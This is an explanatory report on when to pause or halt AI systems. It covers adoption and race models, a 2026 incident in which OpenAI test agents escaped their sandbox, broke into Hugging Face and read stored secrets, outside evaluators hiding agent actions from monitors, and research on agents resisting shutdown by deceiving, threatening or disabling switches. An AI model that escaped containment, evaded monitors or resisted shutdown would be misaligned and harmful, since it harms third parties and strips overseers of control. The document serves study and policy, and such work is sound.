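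Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model by assuming an initial 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector is stuck. Damages range from one to five times the sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because short delays matter less when most of the benefits are far in the future.

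Adoption is slow partly because people in the model learn little each year. If nothing goes wrong, the probability of disaster falls from 20 per cent to 8.4 per cent after 20 years and 3.3 per cent after 40. Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to treat its conclusions with caution.

They assume that people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only in use. In his two-period model, each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a damage d larger than b. The more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm. If they can undo the adoption, adopting fully in the first period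 is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, where μ is the probability of harm and δ discounts the second period. With b = 10, d = 70 and no discounting, this is positive when μ is below 25 per cent, the same threshold as for a switch that never fails.

Gans compares first-period adoption with what a planner would choose if there were no prospect of learning. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt without that prospect, and a pessimist is one who would not.

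| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory, over time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The cautious rule can fail for a pessimistic planner who cannot undo adoption. With the same numbers and a 15 per cent chance of harm, each period of adoption is worth −0.5, so a planner who could learn nothing would adopt nothing. A planner who learns from use does best to adopt at about 47 per cent of full scale immediately, for an expected gain of about 1.5, even though withdrawal is impossible. If no harm appears at that scale, the planner can be confident enough to adopt fully.

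The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects but may miss what happens once people change their behaviour in response, as students might when AI can write their essays. Learning from use is much less attractive when the first clear sign of harm is the harm people most wanted to avoid. In *The right way to regulate AI* (Oman Observer), Gans recommends running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and finding ways to make adoption more reversible.

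*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down, so a halt in this model means going no further. The regulator does not know what the firm knows or how much the firm stands to gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may grow in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator works out the path it would choose with only its own information and forbids the firm to go faster, but the firm may go slower if it has learned something worrying. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy that both provides that guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it midway.

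Pausing the development of stronger systems is different from halting the ones already in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of advancing to a more capable model from the danger of operating the current one. A development pause removes the first danger while it lasts but not the second, so it is worthwhile only if safety research makes good use of the time. Gan considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI and delay development by no more than a year. In his main scenario, the last and most capable model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without protection. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times, which would take 17.2 months with all of a laboratory's computing power. The regulator has 30 months in total, so it can meet both limits only if safety research is at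 least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes.

Gan examines a plan to do only safety research at first and then repeat the original development path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, and can devote much of the rest to safety. At the lowest productivity for which one version of this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

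*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a single firm that can run a limited trial, as well as wait or deploy fully. In the model, more uncertainty about future AI raises the value of waiting and of running a pilot, but doesn't change the value of full deployment. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns from it is worth more than it costs. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, does not test the model on data from firms.

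### The cost of delay

All of these models count the benefits that people miss while they wait, but mostly as delayed income. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that some of the loss is permanent, because about 170,000 people die every day and AI far more capable than people might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If people alive today can expect another 40 years without it and 1,400 with it, launching immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

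That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety improves, and finds that the best delay is often a few years and is longest when safety improves at a moderate to slow rate. A simplified version of his model shows why. Suppose people care only about living to see a successful launch, 2.5 per cent of them die each year, and the risk from launching starts at 60 per cent. If safety work reduces that risk at a rate of 50 per cent a year, they should wait about five years, by which time most of the danger has gone. At 10 per cent a year, they should wait 11 years. At 2 per cent a year, they should wait only about four years, because further delay reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths.

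*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent can be rational for humanity, and warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations to later work. If future generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss, while a delay of a few years does them little harm. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts that this focus on existing people may not be correct, but defends it as one component of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he is among the people whose lives Bostrom counts, and he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

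Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A late pause lets people study the system they intend to deploy, but Gan's model shows that it comes too late to avoid the risks already taken during development. A late pause also requires people to keep a very capable system switched off or confined just when its benefits are closest.

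## Will the holders notice in time and be willing to press?

The rules for waiting and pressing assume that the holders see each warning and act on it promptly. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that real holders can fall far short of this.

### How long it took to notice

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence, with times in UTC:

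| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd activity in the research network. Staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and take the service offline. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face. |
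| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. |
| 13 July | The break-in ends. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool flags odd activity inside OpenAI. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use and training of the research model mainly responsible. |

OpenAI realised its models were responsible a week after the break-in ended, so its halt prevented none of the harm done to Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had caught the intruder first, but it had no way to shut the models down. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

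If the harm built up evenly over 48 hours, a halt after d hours would have prevented a share of 1 − d/48, which is 98 per cent after one hour, 73 per cent after 13 hours and nothing after 48. In an earlier example, the switch was worth having only if it prevented more than 43 per cent of the expected loss. To prevent that share here, the holders would have had to halt the system within about 27 hours.

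The real harm came faster at the start. Agents were sharing stolen credentials with one another within half an hour of the first theft, and by early the next morning they had administrative access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Even after the agents are stopped, the victim still has to replace any stolen passwords.

The alert of 27 June was a much better opportunity, because a halt then could have prevented everything that followed. OpenAI had noticed the activity and could have stopped the test, but its staff did not think that was necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the alert among several signs that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Whether the staff's judgement was unreasonable at the time partly depends on how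 many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not published that number.

The interruption from 5 to 7 July achieved little. OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found, but the agents found another within a day. A pause is only as useful as what the holders learn from it, and they did not learn in those two days what the agents would try next.

Even after the alert of 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine they were running on. They also solved one of their assigned tasks, three minutes before the halt began. Staff took until 25 July to shut down everything related to the research model, and four days later they found and shut down one more version from the same family.

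In the second incident, in September, a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. This time the monitoring worked and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule that staff should pause any activity behind a highest-priority alert unless they could conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert had that priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

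OpenAI then built a central off switch for its research systems, which it describes in *Control Room*. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number against a central list before producing any output. Once someone cancels the number, the job gets no more output, even if its own program ignores an order to stop. OpenAI puts the longest delay at 35 seconds. If the central system fails, output stops.

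The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to press. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear it, so the process could take about an hour. If the first theft on 11 July had triggered this process, the halt would have come at about 05:40. That is half an hour after the agents shared the first credentials, but ten hours before they ran any commands on Hugging Face's machines.

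OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but this is the company's own estimate, made afterwards. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the 35-second figure and no count of how often false alarms have stopped jobs.

### What the companies were willing to halt

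OpenAI halted a good deal of work after July. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no monetary figure. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

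Part of the reason was OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It had come to this conclusion the night before. It slowed the release while it tightened its controls. When it released Astra in September, it limited access to the most powerful hacking tools and acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate computer security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

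OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, for 11 days. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian agency report, links the pause to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. OpenAI links it to the model that reached the outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun before the 25 September disclosure, which fits OpenAI's account better.

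OpenAI learned more from this pause than from the one in early July. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". It may still have found routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the repairs.

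Also in September, OpenAI abandoned the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for this.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It dropped the promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is an argument against a long pause in development that rivals do not match, and it gives much less reason to keep running a particular system that is breaking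 into another company's computers.

Anthropic still paused after dropping the promise. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei conceded that they would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

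Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors, which is plausible but is the news agency's own interpretation.

These cases show that AI companies will accept delays of weeks. They mostly involved training, internal use or models not yet on sale, so few customers lost anything they relied on. They are weaker evidence that a company would withdraw a product thousands of businesses depend on.

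### Racing against a rival

Anthropic's argument is about competition. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out a real-options model in which competition removes the value of waiting altogether. Two rivals can each deploy a very advanced AI system at a cost of I. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its makers intend, and it is then worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D, whichever of them deployed it. The rival that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

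Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a firm compares leading with following. Tan assumes that S is close to zero, because the winner takes nearly everything. If I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 300 and S is zero, three rules for deploying give very different results:

| Deploy if | Formula | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|
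| Leading is better than following | I/π | 12.5 |
| The leader expects a gain | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 87.5 |
| The two rivals together expect a gain | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | 162.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". If V is 50, a firm expects to lose 30 by deploying and 60 by letting its rival deploy. It therefore deploys, even though both firms would be better off if neither did. Doubling D makes the catastrophe worse but does not deter the firm, because the first threshold stays at 12.5. The second rises to 162.5, so the region grows.

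Firms that trust their own safety work more than their rival's have even more reason to hurry. If a firm believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 70 per cent chance, the difference is worth 0.1 × 300 = 30 to it. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the firm would deploy even a system with no commercial value.

Tan proposes making only the leader liable for a further sum if its system turns out to be misaligned. With these numbers, a liability of 300 raises the first threshold to 87.5, and a liability of 600, twice D, raises it to the joint optimum of 162.5. Guaranteeing the loser about 46 per cent of the prize would do the same. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller sum would still help, particularly against disasters that people would survive.

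The description of the collateral does not quite match the formula. Tan suggests that a firm should forfeit the collateral for deploying without a safety certificate, even if no harm follows, but in the formula the firm loses it only if the system is misaligned. A certain forfeit of 120 would deter a firm as much as the conditional 600.

The main result assumes that if one firm holds back, its rival will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r, and that otherwise nobody does and both get zero. Deploying is then better than waiting only if πV − I is more than (1 − r)(1 − π)D. With V at 50, a firm should deploy only if r is above 50 per cent. If D doubles, r has to be above 75 per cent. So a worse catastrophe deters a firm that thinks its rival might also hold back, and D cancels out of the decision completely only when r is 1.

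*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models that possibility and finds that a sufficiently bad catastrophe can make the frontrunner pause. Suppose winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and the frontrunner has a 60 per cent chance of winning if both sides behave alike. Racing multiplies its odds of winning by about 2.7 but brings a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. By the paper's formulas, if the rival pauses, the frontrunner should pause too when a catastrophe is at least 1.5 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, that threshold rises to about 5.2 times. This supports Anthropic's view that pausing alone is harder to justify, but it does not show that a firm should never pause alone.

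Tan also leaves out the option to halt, since deployment ends the game. More research time makes the system safer, but the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment and do not include the value of waiting. An off switch that let the leader stop 80 per cent of catastrophes after deployment would lower the second threshold from 87.5 to 27.5 and leave the first at 12.5, so it would make the race less dangerous without slowing anyone down.

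According to Tan, a limited disaster will not slow the race unless it changes the payoffs. The pauses of 2026 seem to count against this because OpenAI's first one directly followed such an incident. But they lasted only weeks, and the incident may have changed OpenAI's payoffs by exposing it to blame and legal trouble that its rivals did not face.

Experiments on AI races are still very simple. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose in each round between a safe move, which takes them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which takes them 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also has a higher immediate payoff, but each one raises the risk that the winner will suffer a setback. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development suggests that the developer in second place may be the least willing to halt, although a game for a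 small prize is very different from a decision by a company's board.

### Deciding in advance

Holders who expect to be reluctant at the critical moment can bind themselves in advance. In the earlier example, running a system for one more period is worth 10 − 70u, where u is the probability that it is unsound. Suppose 60 per cent of alerts are minor, with u at 5 per cent, and the rest are serious, with u at 40 per cent. Carrying on is worth 6.5 after a minor alert and −18 after a serious one.

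A manager who halts the system only after serious alerts earns the company an average of 0.6 × 6.5 = 3.9 per alert. A manager who expects to be blamed for the delay, and counts that blame as a personal loss of 30, will not halt the system until u is above 57 per cent. That manager ignores both kinds of alert and costs the company an average of 3.3 per alert. A rule of halting the system after every alert yields 0. The company should therefore adopt the rule if it thinks there is more than a 54 per cent chance that its manager will be reluctant.

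OpenAI's 30-minute rule is less rigid and does better. It makes halting the default and requires staff to justify carrying on. If they can clear 80 per cent of minor alerts and never wrongly clear a serious one, the rule yields 3.1, which is most of what the ideal manager would achieve. It works only if a reluctant manager cannot declare every alert false, so someone with no stake in the project should decide which alerts are false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when the staff it has alerted do not respond.

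Discretion is better when alarms are poor and the people on duty have useful information that a rule would ignore. It is also better when a sudden halt is dangerous, as it might be in a hospital, or when an outsider could set off the alarm to shut the system down.

If a company can withdraw a promise by itself, as Anthropic did in February, the promise binds it only as long as it chooses. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling for their models' capabilities until they can monitor the models better. One measure of capability he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Exame points out that laboratories use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing this score.

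Rivals would also need to be able to see whether others were keeping to the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a longer delay between a firm's internal progress and its public releases makes breaking a joint slowdown more attractive, because the firm can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Amodei argues that only legislation can secure general compliance.

### What the law requires

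The clearest existing duty is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement was to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

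Article 14 requires that people be able to stop a system, but does not specify when they should. Article 26 partly does, by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These organisations must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

Neither duty would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, even if they had taken place in Europe after these dates. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Amodei's proposals for US law would partly cover this gap by requiring companies to assess the risks before each new round of training and before using a model internally.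 The office of US Representative Lieu has also publicised a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

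## Why might an AI system take the option away?

People caused the delays at OpenAI by misjudging one alert and taking hours to act on another. An agent can also take the switch away from its holders. The earlier calculations allowed for this with h, the chance that the switch stops working while the holders wait, and treated h as fixed. But if the agent has a reason to interfere, h depends on the agent's goals and on what it expects the holders to do.

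### Why most goals favour carrying on

The purchasing agent had a reason to avoid a halt because a halted agent fills no orders. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that an agent with almost any goal would have such a reason. Their claim, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that we can expect most capable agents to pursue them, even without knowing the agents' final goals (Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). Staying in operation is the most obvious example. Others include acquiring resources and keeping one's final goals unchanged. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*).

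An AI system might take the option away because stopping leaves it fewer outcomes to choose from. Suppose an agent can stop now, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. Carrying on is therefore best for three quarters of possible goals, and with 99 other outcomes it would be best for 99 per cent. Conitzer also mentions game-playing agents that researchers trained to seek out novelty. The agents learned to avoid dying, even though death only sent them back to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar.

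Tarsney finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's goals, an observer often cannot tell which of two options gives it more power. For example, a purchasing agent might have to choose between a larger budget and more suppliers, and each would suit some goals better. Stopping and carrying on are probably easier to compare, because an agent that carries on can usually still stop later. Tarsney expects the prediction to be most reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete power.

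The incentive is dangerous only if people fail to train it away. Tarsney explains that people who worry about it usually believe that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that developers cannot be very confident before deployment that they have instilled the right ones. He is unsure whether that will be difficult.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals. Continuing to run helps the purchasing agent fill orders, but if it also aims to respect its managers' wishes, continuing after they tell it to stop works against that aim. We can't infer that it will resist shutdown without knowing how much weight it gives each goal. Thorstad is mainly concerned with existential catastrophes such as human extinction, which he points out would defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

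Carlsmith considers a similar possibility in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), that training AI systems not to seek power may be fairly easy if people try. He still expects that, by default, the incentive will show in the behaviour of systems that plan strategically in pursuit of "problematic objectives". Thorstad questions whether agents would have such objectives, so the two disagree less about the incentive than about how often agents will end up with bad goals. The holders of an off switch also care about harms much smaller than extinction, and an agent that gives enormous weight to human survival could still give very little to a manager's wish to stop it at noon.

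### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to build an agent without this incentive. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It should also not deceive them, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and should pass these habits on to any agents it builds. They studied the off switch because it raises the same difficulties on a small scale, and did not expect engineers literally to fit such buttons. They looked for a utility function that would:

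- make the agent shut down when someone presses its shutdown button;
- give it no reason to prevent people from pressing the button;
- give it no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
- make it build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise have it pursue its normal goal.

An agent that wanted its shutdown button pressed but could not reach it might do damage on purpose until its programmers pressed it. A fixed reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to prevent a press if the reward is too low and to cause one if it is too high. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

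*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) omits the requirement about building other agents, which gives the three-part shutdown problem defined at the start. MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, does not pose this problem because it has no information that people can switch it off and no way to stop them. The problem arises with agents that could disable the switch, copy themselves to other machines or talk people out of shutting them down.

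### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley considers a moment when an agent can try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, leave the decision to them, or try to cause a press. Suppose the purchasing agent expects to fill 100 more orders if it keeps running. The table shows the expected value of each action, first if shutting down is worth nothing to the agent and then if it is worth 120 orders.

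| Action | Chance of a press | Expected value if shutting down is worth 0 | Expected value if shutting down is worth 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 90 | 102 |
| Leave | 30% | 70 | 106 |
| Cause | 90% | 10 | 118 |

If carrying on is worth more to an agent than shutting down, it will prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and if shutting down is worth more, it will cause the button to be pressed. Leaving the decision to people can be its best action only if the two outcomes are worth exactly the same to it.

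Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and predicts what it would do after each action.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about the rest of what happens.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind having more of a chance of one and less of the other.
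- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second.

The agent thinks ahead, so it treats each of its three possible actions as a gamble between carrying on and shutting down. Tampering itself does not matter to it, so the gambles differ only in their odds. An agent that prefers to carry on therefore takes the action most likely to let it carry on, and an agent that prefers to shut down takes the action most likely to shut it down. The theorem does not require the agent to maximise expected utility, so it covers more agents than the earlier results of Soares and colleagues.

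Interfering loses the agent nothing in this setting, so the agent will interfere however weakly it prefers one outcome. Even if interfering lowered the chance of a press only from 30 to 29.9 per cent, the agent would gain a tenth of an order and would still interfere. If interfering lost it more than 20 orders, the agent in the first case would leave the button alone.

Thornley argues that useful agents would often care when they shut down, using the example of an agent that discovers facts. The agent may have a short run or a long one, and may find between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short-run outcome with a long-run outcome, and Thornley shows that the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. For example, if it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in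 a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one. In at least 30 pairs, then, it has a preference, and so a reason to influence when it stops. The argument assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's own proposed design drops this assumption.

Useful agents also have to be patient. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, and is indifferent between stopping at once and stopping after a period in which it finds nothing. Then it would give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. Making interference require a sacrifice therefore protects the switch only if the sacrifice is greater than a patient agent will accept. Developers could train a less patient agent, but it would neglect work whose benefits come later.

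### How an agent might respond to a request

Thorstad argues that Thornley's agent lacks important information because nobody has asked it to stop, and such a request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent counts harm to people as well as orders, so that carrying on is worth 100 if it is harmless and −1,000 if it is harmful. If the agent puts the chance of harm at 2 per cent, carrying on has an expected value of 78, compared with 0 for shutting down. If its managers ask it to stop in 90 per cent of harmful cases and 5 per cent of harmless ones, a request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of harm to about 27 per cent and lowers the expected value of carrying on to about −196. The agent still meets all six conditions, but it now prefers to shut down.

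Thornley's theorem implies that the agent would then try to get its shutdown button pressed. Thorstad omits the rule against this from his version of the problem because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe.

The same request has the opposite effect on an agent that counts only orders. Suppose the request raises the chance of a press from 30 to 95 per cent, and the agent can still lower it to 10 per cent. Doing so now gains the agent 85 orders instead of 20. For such an agent, h is therefore highest when the holders have become suspicious and told it so. Explaining a halt beforehand may win the cooperation of an agent that cares about harm, but it gives an agent that does not care a motive and time to prevent the halt. A company that does not know which kind of agent it has should usually halt it before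 explaining why.

Thorstad also replies that an agent may care about obedience itself. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would like to eat something foul it has picked up on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. An agent like this does not meet Thornley's condition of being indifferent to tampering. In the example, an agent that counted disobedience as a loss of 50 orders would leave the button alone, because it would gain only 20 by preventing the press.

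Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained in such an aversion, since it might be too weak. If 1,000 orders were at stake instead of 100, preventing the press would gain the agent 200, which outweighs an aversion worth 50. An agent might therefore behave well throughout training and then interfere when it first has much more to gain.

The aversion might also be too narrow. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking access to its shutdown button, but it might instead hide what it is doing, mislead or threaten people, recruit other agents or build a decoy button. Even after training against each of these, developers could not tell whether the agent had learned a general rule or a list of forbidden methods. Soares and colleagues make a related objection to adding penalties to a utility function. If the agent still has a reason to deceive its programmers, it will look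 for methods that their definition of deception does not cover. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to deceive them.

Thorstad answers that developers need to train in this particular aversion only if the agent would otherwise be prepared to cause a catastrophe and ignore urgent requests to stop. He argues that an agent can fail to do everything people want without being that dangerous, and gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him. The argument is fairly persuasive about extinction but less so about ordinary losses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused serious damage while working on a test that OpenAI had set them. Nobody had yet asked them to stop, so the break-in is not evidence of whether they would have obeyed, but it does show that an agent can do great harm while working on an ordinary task.

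### Counting reward functions

An agent's goals come from its training, and several researchers have tried to work out what share of the goals it could acquire would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) describe an environment as a set of states that the agent moves between by acting, with a reward function that assigns a reward to each state. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. They prove that in many such environments, avoiding shutdown gives the agent the highest long-run average reward under most reward functions.

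The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best state to end up in, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay produces a function that makes the other state best. Each reward function that makes shutdown best therefore has at least one counterpart that doesn't, and usually more, because there are usually many other states where the agent could stay. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states would make it best to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the real scoring system.

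This result concerns termination. An agent that maximises its long-run average would lose nothing from a pause if it were certain to resume, since a finite gap does not change the average. It might still resist a pause during which people meant to retrain it because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that maximises one utility function has a reason to prevent its programmers from replacing that function with another.

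Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in environments with a finite number of states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the result to agents that do not act optimally. The extended result applies to retargetable agents, meaning that changing their goals or other settings can redirect their choices.

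Developers do not choose reward functions at random, however, and training rules out many that would lead to bad behaviour. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning those for which everything the agent did in training was the best thing to do. Often more than one goal fits. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the far end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

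Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent enters a new situation, from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. It can shut down and collect the reward for that state once, or carry on to a recurrent state, which it can visit repeatedly. Later visits count for less, so suppose that all the visits together are worth three immediate ones. If the agent has learned a goal that gives 5 for shutdown and 1 for the recurrent state, shutting down earns 5 and carrying on earns 3, so it shuts down. If the rewards are swapped, shutting down earns 1 and carrying on earns 15, so it carries on. Both goals fit the agent's training equally well, because it visited neither state in training.

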